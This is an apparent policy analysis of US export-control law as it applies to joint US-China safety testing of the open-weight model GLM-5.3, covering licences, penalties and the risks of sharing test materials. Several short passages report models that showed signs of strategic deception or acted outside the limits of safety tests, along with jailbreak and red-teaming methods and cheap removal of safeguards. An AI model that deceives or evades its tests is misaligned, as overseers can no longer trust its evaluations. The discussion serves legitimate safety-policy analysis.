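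Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting are mainly tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Neither government has announced an agenda item on AI testing.

### Trump's own position

The president has been less enthusiastic about the talks than his Treasury Secretary. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The next day, Axios's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that his administration was preparing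 a proposal for the incident channel.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The US had reportedly just signed an AI declaration with nine other countries. When a journalist asked about the declaration on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

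Trump can oppose binding global rules and still agree to a dialogue, because a dialogue is not binding. But officials at CAISI already lack a clear mandate to work with China, and Trump's public scepticism gives them another reason not to volunteer for such work.

### Why an agreement to talk changes no rule

The September announcement is a political commitment. The Senate did not approve it as a treaty, Congress did not pass a law to carry it out, and BIS did not amend the EAR. An exporter's duties come from the statute, the regulations and any licence BIS has issued, so a nonprofit that sent controlled technology to Beijing could not cite a White House fact sheet as a defence.

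The trade truce shows that a summit agreement does not change exporters' obligations until BIS publishes a rule to implement it. Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, and the truce that followed included a pause in BIS's 50% rule, but the rule stayed in force until 10 November. An exporter who relied on news of the truce and shipped to a listed company's subsidiary on 5 November could still have broken the law. BIS has published nothing comparable for the AI dialogue.

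Even a formal science agreement would not necessarily permit joint AI testing. The US and China have had such an agreement since 1979 and renewed it for five years in December 2024. It supports basic research between government agencies and does not exempt anyone from export controls. The State Department said at the renewal that the agreement would not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category in which the US government includes AI.

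The dialogue could still help the nonprofit modestly. The State Department is one of the agencies that review licence applications, and the nonprofit could argue in its application that a joint safety test serves a stated foreign policy aim, though officials could disagree.

### What government officials may share

American officials can discuss CAISI's published reports with Chinese counterparts, as anyone can. They can also publish their agency's own unclassified methods, which would take those methods outside the EAR for everyone.

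Unpublished material that would otherwise need a licence may qualify for License Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the EAR, which lets a federal agency export items for its own official use. The exception also covers items an agency sends to carry out a programme with a foreign government, if the law authorises the programme and the president controls it by other means. If CAISI had such a programme with a Chinese ministry, it could probably use the exception to send some controlled test software. It is doubtful that a dialogue for exchanging "views" counts as a programme.

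Several limits would remain:

- The exception does not override other laws. Officials still could not disclose classified information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority. CAISI holds such information because American developers let it test their models.
- Because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the Entity List, CAISI would apparently still need a licence to send it unpublished software.
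- Congress can restrict what an agency spends on talks. In 2011 staff of the White House science office took part in talks with Chinese officials despite the Wolf Amendment. GAO concluded that they had broken the law, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

The exception also covers contractors outside government who give an agency scientific or technical support, including staff of federally funded research centres, while they are doing that work. A national laboratory's evaluator might therefore be covered when helping CAISI at an official meeting, but would not be when emailing the Chinese participants a week later about a private project.

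The exception does not cover a nonprofit or university just because the government is holding talks on the same subject. The nonprofit's test with the institute is not official use by an agency, even if a federal grant funds the research. The nonprofit also could not use the exception by asking CAISI to forward its software to Beijing, because the exception excludes items that an agency only passes on for a private party. An official's encouragement at a conference would not count as a licence either.

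### What would give evaluators permission

BIS could issue a general licence for safety testing, as it did for 5G standards work with Huawei. A general licence authorises a type of transaction for everyone who meets its conditions. This one could let Americans send EAR99 scoring software to listed organisations, provided the partners published their results. It would matter most to evaluators who want to work with Zhipu or the Beijing academy.

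A BIS guidance note would have less legal effect but might help more evaluators. BIS could confirm, for example, that a project keeps its fundamental research exclusion if it withholds questions for a year to keep them out of training data, or that a public testing protocol counts as a standard. Guidance can explain how a licence requirement applies but cannot remove it, and BIS can change its position, as it did on remote computing.

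A private evaluator could qualify for the government-use exception by working on a named government programme. Section 740.11 lets private parties export in support of a cooperative programme with a foreign government if the agreement is in force and the exporter has a contract with the US agency. A letter of support from the agency would not be enough. If CAISI signed an agreement with a Chinese ministry to test GLM-5.3 and hired the nonprofit to do the American half, the nonprofit could send what the agreement and its contract required, though still not to a listed organisation.

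A programme would be the hardest of the three to obtain, because Congress would probably hear of it early and could cut off its funding.

### Listings and chip rules during the talks

The administration has softened some export measures for diplomatic reasons while tightening others. It has held back DeepSeek's approved listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. But BIS filed its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and a week later it filed the rule that blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Bessent, the official most closely associated with the dialogue, defended the chip restrictions the day after the summit. He called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

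For evaluators, DeepSeek's reprieve is less secure than the chip controls, which BIS wrote into the regulations. The reprieve depends on a decision not to publish an entry that officials have already approved. BIS could publish that entry without notice if the talks in Miami go badly.

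## How evaluators stay within the rules and what caution costs

The nonprofit and the Chinese institute can test GLM-5.3 together without a licence if they publish what they share, or if each runs its own tests and they compare published results. Both methods have a scientific drawback, usually that the questions are no longer secret or that the partners lose the chance to find out why two scores differ. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, but mainly by writing papers and statements. Surveys and publication records suggest that federal scrutiny has discouraged some scientists from working with China, though nobody appears to have measured the effect on AI evaluators.

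### Publishing before sharing

Published material is outside the EAR, so the simplest way to send test materials to China is to put them online first. The nonprofit removes anything that contains know-how for weapons or other controlled items from its tasks and scoring program. It posts the rest on a public site, with no limits on redistribution, and then sends the institute the link. If it emails the files first and posts them a week later, the email is still an export of unpublished material, and the nonprofit is relying on its own classification of the files.

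The main remaining risk is conversation, because an engineer who has published the scoring program may still explain unpublished techniques on a call. The nonprofit can reduce this risk by posting a written account of its methods before the call and asking its staff to keep to it. Publishing does not make it safe to share missile data or other material under the State Department's arms rules, since posting such material could itself be a violation.

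Once the questions are public, the next GLM model may train on them. For programming and mathematics, the partners can instead publish a program that generates questions. For example, it could produce small pieces of software with a flaw in a random place. Each side would run the program with its own random number and get fresh questions of the same kind. This works much less well for biology, where experts have to write each question by hand.

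### Testing in parallel

The partners can also avoid exchanging anything unpublished by agreeing on a public protocol that fixes the model version, the number of attempts at each task, the time limit and the scoring method. Each side then writes its own questions, runs them on its own computers and publishes the results. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call this "coordination" and reserve "collaboration" for joint activity. They conclude that shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to work on together, but warn that tests of chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge could leak sensitive information.

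Parallel testing carries the least legal risk of any method here, though the rule against helping Chinese military intelligence still applies.

Something similar already happens without any agreement. In July 2026, the month CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI launched a new version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These results are hard to compare with CAISI's because the two organisations did not set out to use the same tasks or scales. A shared protocol would make this easier.

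It would not explain every difference. Finding out why two scores for the same model differ, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2, usually means comparing settings and the model's answers line by line. Partners who keep their questions secret cannot do this, and they have to take each other's word that the questions were fair. They can reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each question file before the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the questions, but once the file is published, anyone can check that its owner did not change it.

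### Choosing and screening a partner

The nonprofit needs the institute's full legal name in Chinese and English, its address, and the name of its parent university. It searches the US government's free Consolidated Screening List for all of these, and for any other laboratory where the institute's researchers hold posts. Berkeley Lab uses commercial software for this step, and checks Chinese universities against the China Defence Universities Tracker, an Australian database that the State Department funds. The nonprofit can also check the researchers' recent papers for military funders and co-authors.

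It should then ask the institute who will use the test materials, get the answer in writing and keep a dated record. It also has to search the lists again before each transfer and, if the 50% rule returns in January, check who owns the partner.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the usual checks take little account of the particular technology. An institute that passes them all might be a reasonable partner for testing a model's refusals but a poor one for testing its hacking ability.

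Choosing only unlisted partners also excludes some of the most experienced ones, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### Meeting in Singapore

Meeting in a third country can make visas easier and be less politically awkward than meeting in Beijing or Washington. Singapore's government hosted a conference in April 2025 that produced the Singapore Consensus, a joint list of AI safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

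US export controls still apply to American test materials in Singapore. If the nonprofit sends its scoring program to a laboratory there and the laboratory forwards it to Beijing, the forwarding is a re-export, which US law also controls. Showing the source code to a Chinese colleague in the laboratory's Singapore office is a "deemed re-export" to China. So the partners would need a licence in Singapore for anything that needs one in Beijing. The new licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Singapore also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster, but it does not affect an ordinary scoring program.

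A third country helps more if its own researchers write the test. Questions written by a Singaporean laboratory are generally outside the EAR, unless they contain enough controlled American material. The laboratory could give the same secret test to the nonprofit and the institute and mark both sets of answers, so neither would send the other anything. But someone would have to pay the laboratory, and the nonprofit would have little say in the questions. If the nonprofit's engineers helped write them, they would be supplying American know-how again.

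### Asking BIS

An evaluator who is unsure about a plan can make three kinds of request to BIS.

| Request | What the nonprofit gets | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The control-list code for up to six items, or confirmation that they are EAR99 | 14 days |
| Advisory opinion | BIS's reading of how the EAR apply to a described plan | 30 days |
| Licence | Permission for a particular export to a named recipient | 90 days, or referral to the President |

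The limits come from BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* and *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*. An advisory opinion suits a joint test best, because most of the doubt is about how the rules apply. The nonprofit can request one by email. To find out whether it needs a licence, it has to give BIS all the information it has about the parties and the planned use, plus enough technical detail to check the classification. It could ask, for instance, about holding back questions for a year.

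A favourable answer would be useful evidence of good faith, but it covers only the EAR, so it wouldn't settle whether another department controls the material. BIS can also refuse a licence after saying that one is likely. An unfavourable answer would leave the nonprofit worse off, since it could no longer say that it had misunderstood the rule.

A licence takes longer because other departments review the application. BIS has nine days for a first look, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to a committee. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications the agency processed in 2025.

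This figure is up from an average of 38 days in 2023 and 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. Critics compare it with the 2023 average in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), a survey report for the US-China Business Council, and in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter also says that the Commerce Department has lost about 20% of its staff.

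The official average has a more serious weakness for anyone planning a project with China. It covers only applications that BIS has processed, so an application that has been in the queue for a year does not raise it. Two surveys of exporters found much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on 31 substantive responses from January to March 2026. The median review time was 210 days among the 20 firms that named China as a main market and gave a figure, compared with 135 days among seven other firms. In Zheng's July survey of 31 companies, 31% had licences that had been pending for one to two years.

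Both surveys reached companies through business groups that want faster licensing, and frustrated firms were probably more likely to respond. About two-thirds of the CSIS respondents made chips or worked in the chip industry, and BIS may well treat a nonprofit's test software differently. Still, Zhipu released three GLM models between June and November 2026, so if a licence to share materials for testing one model took 210 days, it could arrive after Zhipu had released two newer ones.

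BIS is very unlikely to license an export to a listed organisation. Between April and December 2025 it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, all for unusual situations such as winding down business in a sanctioned country. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a 2025 law that also requires BIS to report each year to congressional committees on certain applications that involve listed companies. If the nonprofit applied to share a safety test with Zhipu, the application could therefore draw the committees' attention even if BIS refused it.

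### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Agencies normally raise such amounts for inflation each January, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped publication of the price data they need, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists export control penalties among those that stay at their 2025 level.

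Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, but prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully. BIS can also take away a violator's export privileges, which would stop the nonprofit from sending any controlled material abroad, even to a partner in London.

A free scoring program has almost no transaction value, so the fixed amount would apply. If the nonprofit sent a listed institute ten unpublished programs on ten occasions, BIS could count ten violations, with a maximum total penalty of about $3.7 million.

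Penalties are usually far below the maximum. A Californian manufacturer sold about $400,000 worth of cleaning brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, and BIS counted the sales as 18 violations. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports a penalty of $1.7 million, which BIS suspended. The penalty was about a quarter of the legal maximum, but about four times the value of the brushes.

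BIS says that its penalties, including criminal ones, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The civil penalties are less alarming for small organisations than they look, because $95 million of the $108 million for fiscal 2025 came from one case against the chip-design company Cadence. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, which could still be a year's pay for two engineers. BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year, and a nonprofit that made one honest mistake and reported it would have a good chance of getting a letter instead of a fine.

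### What American and Chinese groups have done together

The closest example to a joint test is AgentBench, a benchmark that measures how well models carry out tasks such as querying a database or shopping online. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley presented it at a leading machine-learning conference in May 2024 and put the tasks, software and results online. One of the Tsinghua authors, Jie Tang, had co-founded Zhipu, which BIS blacklisted in January 2025. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted in its title that the listing would hurt such collaboration. Using AgentBench with Zhipu would still be lawful because the benchmark is public, but an American university's lawyers would now look much harder at the months of unpublished work that come before a benchmark's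 release.

Chinese and US companies have worked together on testing through standards. In 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to write security requirements for language models under the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva body. The requirements cover problems such as data leaks and model tampering. GZERO Media called the work a rare collaboration. The companies produced a public document, which fits well with the EAR's exception for standards work.

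Most other contact has been through talks between scientists and policy researchers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, lists several examples:

- The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019, with private funding. They published a glossary of AI terms in both countries' usage in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.
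- The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior scientists together five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines", including AI that copies itself without permission.
- The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Concordia AI published joint papers in 2024 and 2025 on assessing AI risks and on safety as a global public good.
- Staff of the Safe AI Forum, the American nonprofit that runs the scientists' dialogues, met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for advanced models.

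The work has continued since then. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Its 12 authors, from China and Western countries, discuss how each government could check whether the other was keeping a promise about AI safety.

Li argues that research cooperation "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. The examples show that research cooperation survived, but they are weaker evidence that it grew, since the largest dialogue and the scientists' meetings both began before 2025. They involve exchanges of opinions, definitions and drafts, which the export rules barely cover. None appears to have involved secret test questions, unpublished hacking tools or access to another side's computers. It is hard to tell whether the law deterred the participants from going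 further or whether they never wanted to.

### Evidence that scrutiny deters research

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known survey, reports answers from 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. It ran from December 2021 to March 2022, as the Justice Department was ending its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which it had also prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese ties. About 42% of the scientists were afraid to conduct research, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

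These figures are high, but they reflect how scientists felt at a particularly tense time. Those who felt threatened may have been more likely to reply. The survey had no comparison group of other American scientists and could not show how many people had turned down a project.

Publication records are better evidence of what scientists did. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 113,000 American scientists between 2010 and 2021. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. After that, the productivity of scientists who had earlier worked with Chinese co-authors fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with people in other countries. The difference was clearer when the researchers took citations into account, and larger in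 fields with more NIH money.

*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) found that after the China Initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans moved away from American co-authors, and the average quality of their papers fell.

The pandemic complicates both studies. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, longer than most countries, so collaborations with China would have suffered more than others even without the investigations. Comparing scientists with different foreign partners does not fully remove this problem. However, the investigations started more than a year before the pandemic, which suggests they had some effect.

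AI research seems to have held up better. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and stayed first. Their complete data end in 2022, so they cover the China Initiative but not the listing of Zhipu or the recent bills in Congress. China could also have stayed first while the number of collaborations fell, and most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author.

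The journalist Will Knight (2026) counted more recent collaborations for WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*. At NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell only slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

None of this evidence measures evaluators directly. Most of the scientists in the surveys and publication studies worked at universities, many with federal grants, while the nonprofit has private money and may publish reports instead of journal papers. A test that a director rejects after calling a lawyer does not appear in any publication database. No published survey appears to have asked AI evaluators whether they have turned down lawful work with Chinese partners, though one would be cheap to run.

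### Why a small nonprofit may say no

The companies that told CSIS about licensing delays were mostly well equipped to deal with them. About 94% had full-time export compliance staff, yet 40% had also hired outside consultants or lawyers to help get licences. Several had paid law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where an application stood. A nonprofit with 15 employees has no compliance department and would need outside advice. If a lawyer charges $800 an hour and needs 40 hours to review the joint test, that advice costs $32,000, which may be more than the computing costs.

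Free help from the government has become harder to get. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS postponed its annual conference for exporters, according to Zheng, and has reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees. The committee on emerging technology is an exception, and it is the natural place for evaluators to raise questions.

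Evaluators often worry more about relationships than about money. The nonprofit's donors may not object to the project but may not want to explain it to a congressional committee. If the nonprofit also tests models for the US government, an official may prefer a contractor with no Chinese partner, and does not have to give a reason.

Evaluators depend even more on American AI developers, who give them access to unreleased models and to versions without the usual safeguards. The developers provide this access voluntarily and under confidentiality agreements, and can withdraw it at any time. They are also wary of China. Anthropic, for example, has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services since September 2025. A developer that learned of a visiting researcher from Beijing might reasonably ask who else could see its model. The nonprofit could address this concern by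 separating its offices, accounts and staff, but a small organisation may not have enough people to do so.

A joint test might produce one good paper, but losing access to a leading American developer could end most of the nonprofit's other work. A director who fully understands the law may therefore still be making a sensible decision for the organisation by turning down the institute. The loss falls mostly on people outside the organisation, who go without a finding about GLM-5.3 that both countries would have had reason to trust.

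## Should the limits reach tests of public models?

Whether the United States should accept the loss of joint findings depends on what a joint test would give China. There is a good case against sharing tests of hacking or weapons ability, but a weak one against sharing tests of whether a public model refuses harmful requests. Most published arguments are about governments or safety research in general. Few people have discussed two private institutions testing a model that anyone can download, so the existing arguments have to be applied to that case.

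Three versions of the joint test bring out the differences:

- In a refusal test, the partners send GLM-5.3 several thousand harmful requests in English and Chinese and count how many it refuses.
- In a cyberattack test, they give the model tools and a practice network, and use every method they know to get it to break in.
- For a private question set, they write 1,000 questions on programming and science together and keep them secret, so that they can also test later models.

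### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues give the most careful account of how cooperation on AI safety could go wrong. Such cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about matters other than AI, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

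They judged four areas of research against these risks. They concluded that cooperation would be easier on shared protocols and on verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. They considered shared infrastructure and evaluations harder to cooperate on, but did not advise against either.

A joint test of GLM-5.3 is an evaluation, so it falls in the harder half of the ranking. But the researchers' view of an evaluation depends heavily on what it tests. They think a test of cyberattack ability may require partners to reveal sensitive information, while a test of whether a model produces false or biased text would not. They see limited risk in writing a dataset together, and more in joint exercises where a partner needs access to the evaluator's systems. By this reasoning, the refusal test and the private question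 set are fairly safe if each side uses its own computers.

Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so their ranking cannot settle whether the risks are worth taking.

### Does testing teach a rival to build better models?

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the think tank RAND, warned that an evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could also help to train that ability. A developer can have a model attempt the test's tasks thousands of times and adjust its weights to make the successful approaches more likely. A good test with automatic scoring is therefore close to training material.

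Methods for drawing out a model's full ability can be even more useful to a developer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators use this instruction, and some developers have built it into their products.

China would probably gain little from a joint cyberattack test, because Zhipu already knows how to train a model to hack. The House Homeland Security Committee report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, even if Chinese researchers will discover most American techniques anyway. That is a good reason to protect a leading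 American laboratory's unpublished method, but a weaker reason to protect a nonprofit's practice network.

A refusal test mostly helps a developer make its model refuse more harmful requests, and American officials complain that Chinese models refuse too few. RAND still worried that China might use safer AI in more dangerous places, including its armed forces. It compared this to a driver taking more risks after getting better seatbelts and brakes. American officials once had a similar fear about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because Pakistan might have responded by keeping its weapons at higher readiness.

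The seatbelt argument is hard to apply to an open-weight model. The argument counts against any improvement in GLM-5.3's safeguards, including one that Zhipu makes by itself. Weak safeguards also help criminals everywhere.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, but the comparison is still useful. A refusal test easily meets this standard. A cyberattack test fails it if the partners share an automated attack system, but might meet it if they share only the number of attempts and the time limits. The programming questions are harder to judge, since Zhipu could train on them if they leaked.

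### Does a test of a dangerous ability show what to aim for?

Someone who wants to build a model with a dangerous ability needs a way to measure progress, and Bucknall and colleagues note that a numerical test provides one. A developer who learns where models usually stall in a simulated attack knows what to work on. But the British and American governments published that information for Kimi K3, so excluding Chinese evaluators from a joint test would not hide it. Biology tests are different, because an expert's choice of questions can reveal which steps in making a pathogen are the real obstacles.

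In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share how to run tests but not what the tests contain. They could discuss how to organise a red team (a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) or how to use another AI model in place of human attackers. They could also compare ways of running laboratory studies in which people of varying skill, helped by a model, attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Each country would keep its techniques for getting models to misbehave secret.

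This rule is stricter than US law. Under it, the nonprofit could give the institute its protocol for the refusal test but not its most effective prompts, which the EAR normally allow it to send to an unlisted university.

The main danger with the private question set is to the test itself. If the institute passed the questions to Zhipu, the next GLM model might get an inflated score. Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of secure systems that can test a model while keeping the questions private, though the other partner would still have to trust that the questions were fair.

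### Can a Chinese partner refuse its government?

Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that it cannot. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) cites the policy of military-civil fusion and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all citizens and organisations, including universities, to help with intelligence work. He accepts that practical difficulties slow the army's use of civilian technology, but thinks no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse".

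The nonprofit should therefore assume that anything it gives the institute could reach the Chinese military. The military would gain almost nothing from a count of refusals, and it can already download a public protocol. An automated system for attacking practice networks would be much more useful to it. Remler's argument is a strong reason not to share such a system with the institute, but it adds little to the case against a refusal test.

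State control also affects what the institute can publish. Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", so a university there could hardly report that GLM-5.3 wrongly refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The partners would have to leave political subjects out of the refusal test, or the nonprofit would have to publish that part alone. Either way, the collaboration would not make findings on those subjects more trustworthy than American ones.

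### Does cooperation lend standing to blacklisted companies?

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made the bluntest case against cooperation. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they wrote that it should be "earned, not assumed". Their main precedent is Westinghouse, an American company whose reactor design China adopted in 2006. Over the next decade, organisations tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They expected Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for looser limits on American technology.

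A nonprofit running a refusal test could lose only its list of rude and dangerous questions, which is far less valuable than the designs Westinghouse had to lose. The concern about bargaining applies more to governments, since a nonprofit has no export controls to trade away.

Reputation is a more realistic worry. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that they can compare the evidence. The programme's leaders include Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributors include the British Standards Institution, but also Huawei, which is on the Entity List, and Alibaba and Baidu, which the Pentagon calls military companies. Appearing beside respected foreign experts probably improves these companies' reputations.

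Unlike a joint report, a test can embarrass the company. Zhipu would gain no standing if the partners found that GLM-5.3 complied with most harmful requests. A good result would help Zhipu, which already advertises favourable rankings. The partners could limit that benefit by publishing scores for several models side by side and not declaring any of them safe.

### What difference does a public model make?

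*The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, by Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China (2026), argues that open-weight models are an unusually good subject for cooperation because researchers anywhere can inspect the weights, so neither country has to trust the other's account of them. This is true of the models, but the legal difficulty lies mostly in the unpublished test materials. The argument therefore supports joint tests that use public tools, but it does not settle what else the partners may share.

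It works well for the refusal test. The House committees say that anyone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so a list of prompts that defeat those safeguards would save an attacker only a little money.

Secrecy matters more for the cyberattack test because the model is public. If the partners found a method that doubled a model's success at hacking, and the method leaked, the developer of a closed model could change the model or block the people who misused it. Zhipu could do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, so the method would keep working on those copies.

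### Would a joint test find more than separate tests?

The United States and China both have reason to fear what these models can do. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States can benefit from narrow cooperation without trusting China or sharing its best models, because a cyber incident can spread through third countries and shared software. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from OpenAI and Google.

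In another case described by the House committees, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen present this as a warning about Chinese AI. The attack also illustrates a danger that China shares, since someone could use the same tool against banks in Shanghai.

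These incidents give both countries good reasons to test models, but they don't show that the two should test them together. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler says he would rather test Chinese models with allies. He praises the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which took days, and proposes making such work permanent with close partners and extending it to countries such as India, Israel and Taiwan. He estimates that a well-equipped CAISI that regularly tests Chinese models would cost $60 million a year. He expects Beijing to find allied evidence much harder to dismiss as American protectionism. He may be right about opinion in other countries, but Chinese developers could still dismiss a study by America's allies, which would be harder to do if it had a Chinese co-author.

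A Chinese partner also brings language and cultural knowledge, which Bucknall and colleagues consider especially useful for testing models in several languages. This knowledge would help with the refusal test, though Chinese speakers in the United States could supply much of it. Nobody appears to have published an example of American and Chinese evaluators together finding a danger that they would have missed separately. They have rarely tried testing together, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

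Chinese evaluators will continue to test models whatever Washington does. Knight and Singer report that in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in seven areas of risk. The laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would engage in strategic deception. The limits therefore cannot stop China from learning to test models, but China's ability to do so without American help also weakens the case for cooperation.

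Americans who stay away don't learn how the Chinese tests work. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's precautions will assume the worst and race harder. RAND also wanted some contact, despite its worries about technology. Sharing permissive action links with the Soviet Union went well partly because the two countries' experts had dealt with each other before. RAND would start with subjects such as incident reporting, where China has practical experience and Americans would reveal little.

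Broad rules also deter harmless work, although the evidence comes from university scientists, not evaluators. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which a company that could be liable for what its model tells foreigners has a reason to test the model carefully. That incentive works on American developers but doesn't encourage a nonprofit to test GLM-5.3.

### Four proposals for changing the rules

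The table shows what each proposal would mean for the nonprofit and an unlisted Chinese institute.

| Option | Refusal test | Cyberattack test | Private question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Normally lawful | Lawful with public exploits; sharing an unpublished attack system probably needs a licence | Normally lawful on ordinary subjects |
| Safe harbour for public models | Lawful, with more certainty | No change, unless it includes controlled items | Lawful, with more certainty |
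| BIS guidance note | No change in the law, but written confirmation | No change in the law, but a clearer boundary | No change in the law, but written confirmation |
| Government-run channel | Officials compare methods; the nonprofit gains no new rights | Officials compare methods; the nonprofit gains no new rights | Officials compare methods; the nonprofit gains no new rights |
| Ban on joint research | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

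A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues propose one for biosecurity tests, and suggest that organisations screen their staff, keep records for the government to review and undergo periodic audits. OpenAI asked for a similar general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues' version would probably exclude China, so BIS would need to write a different one for joint tests there.

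That version could cover only public models and uncontrolled materials but, like a general licence, include civilian partners on the Entity List. It would mainly add certainty for work with an unlisted institute. A safe harbour that included automated attack systems would release the materials that supporters of limits have the best reason to protect.

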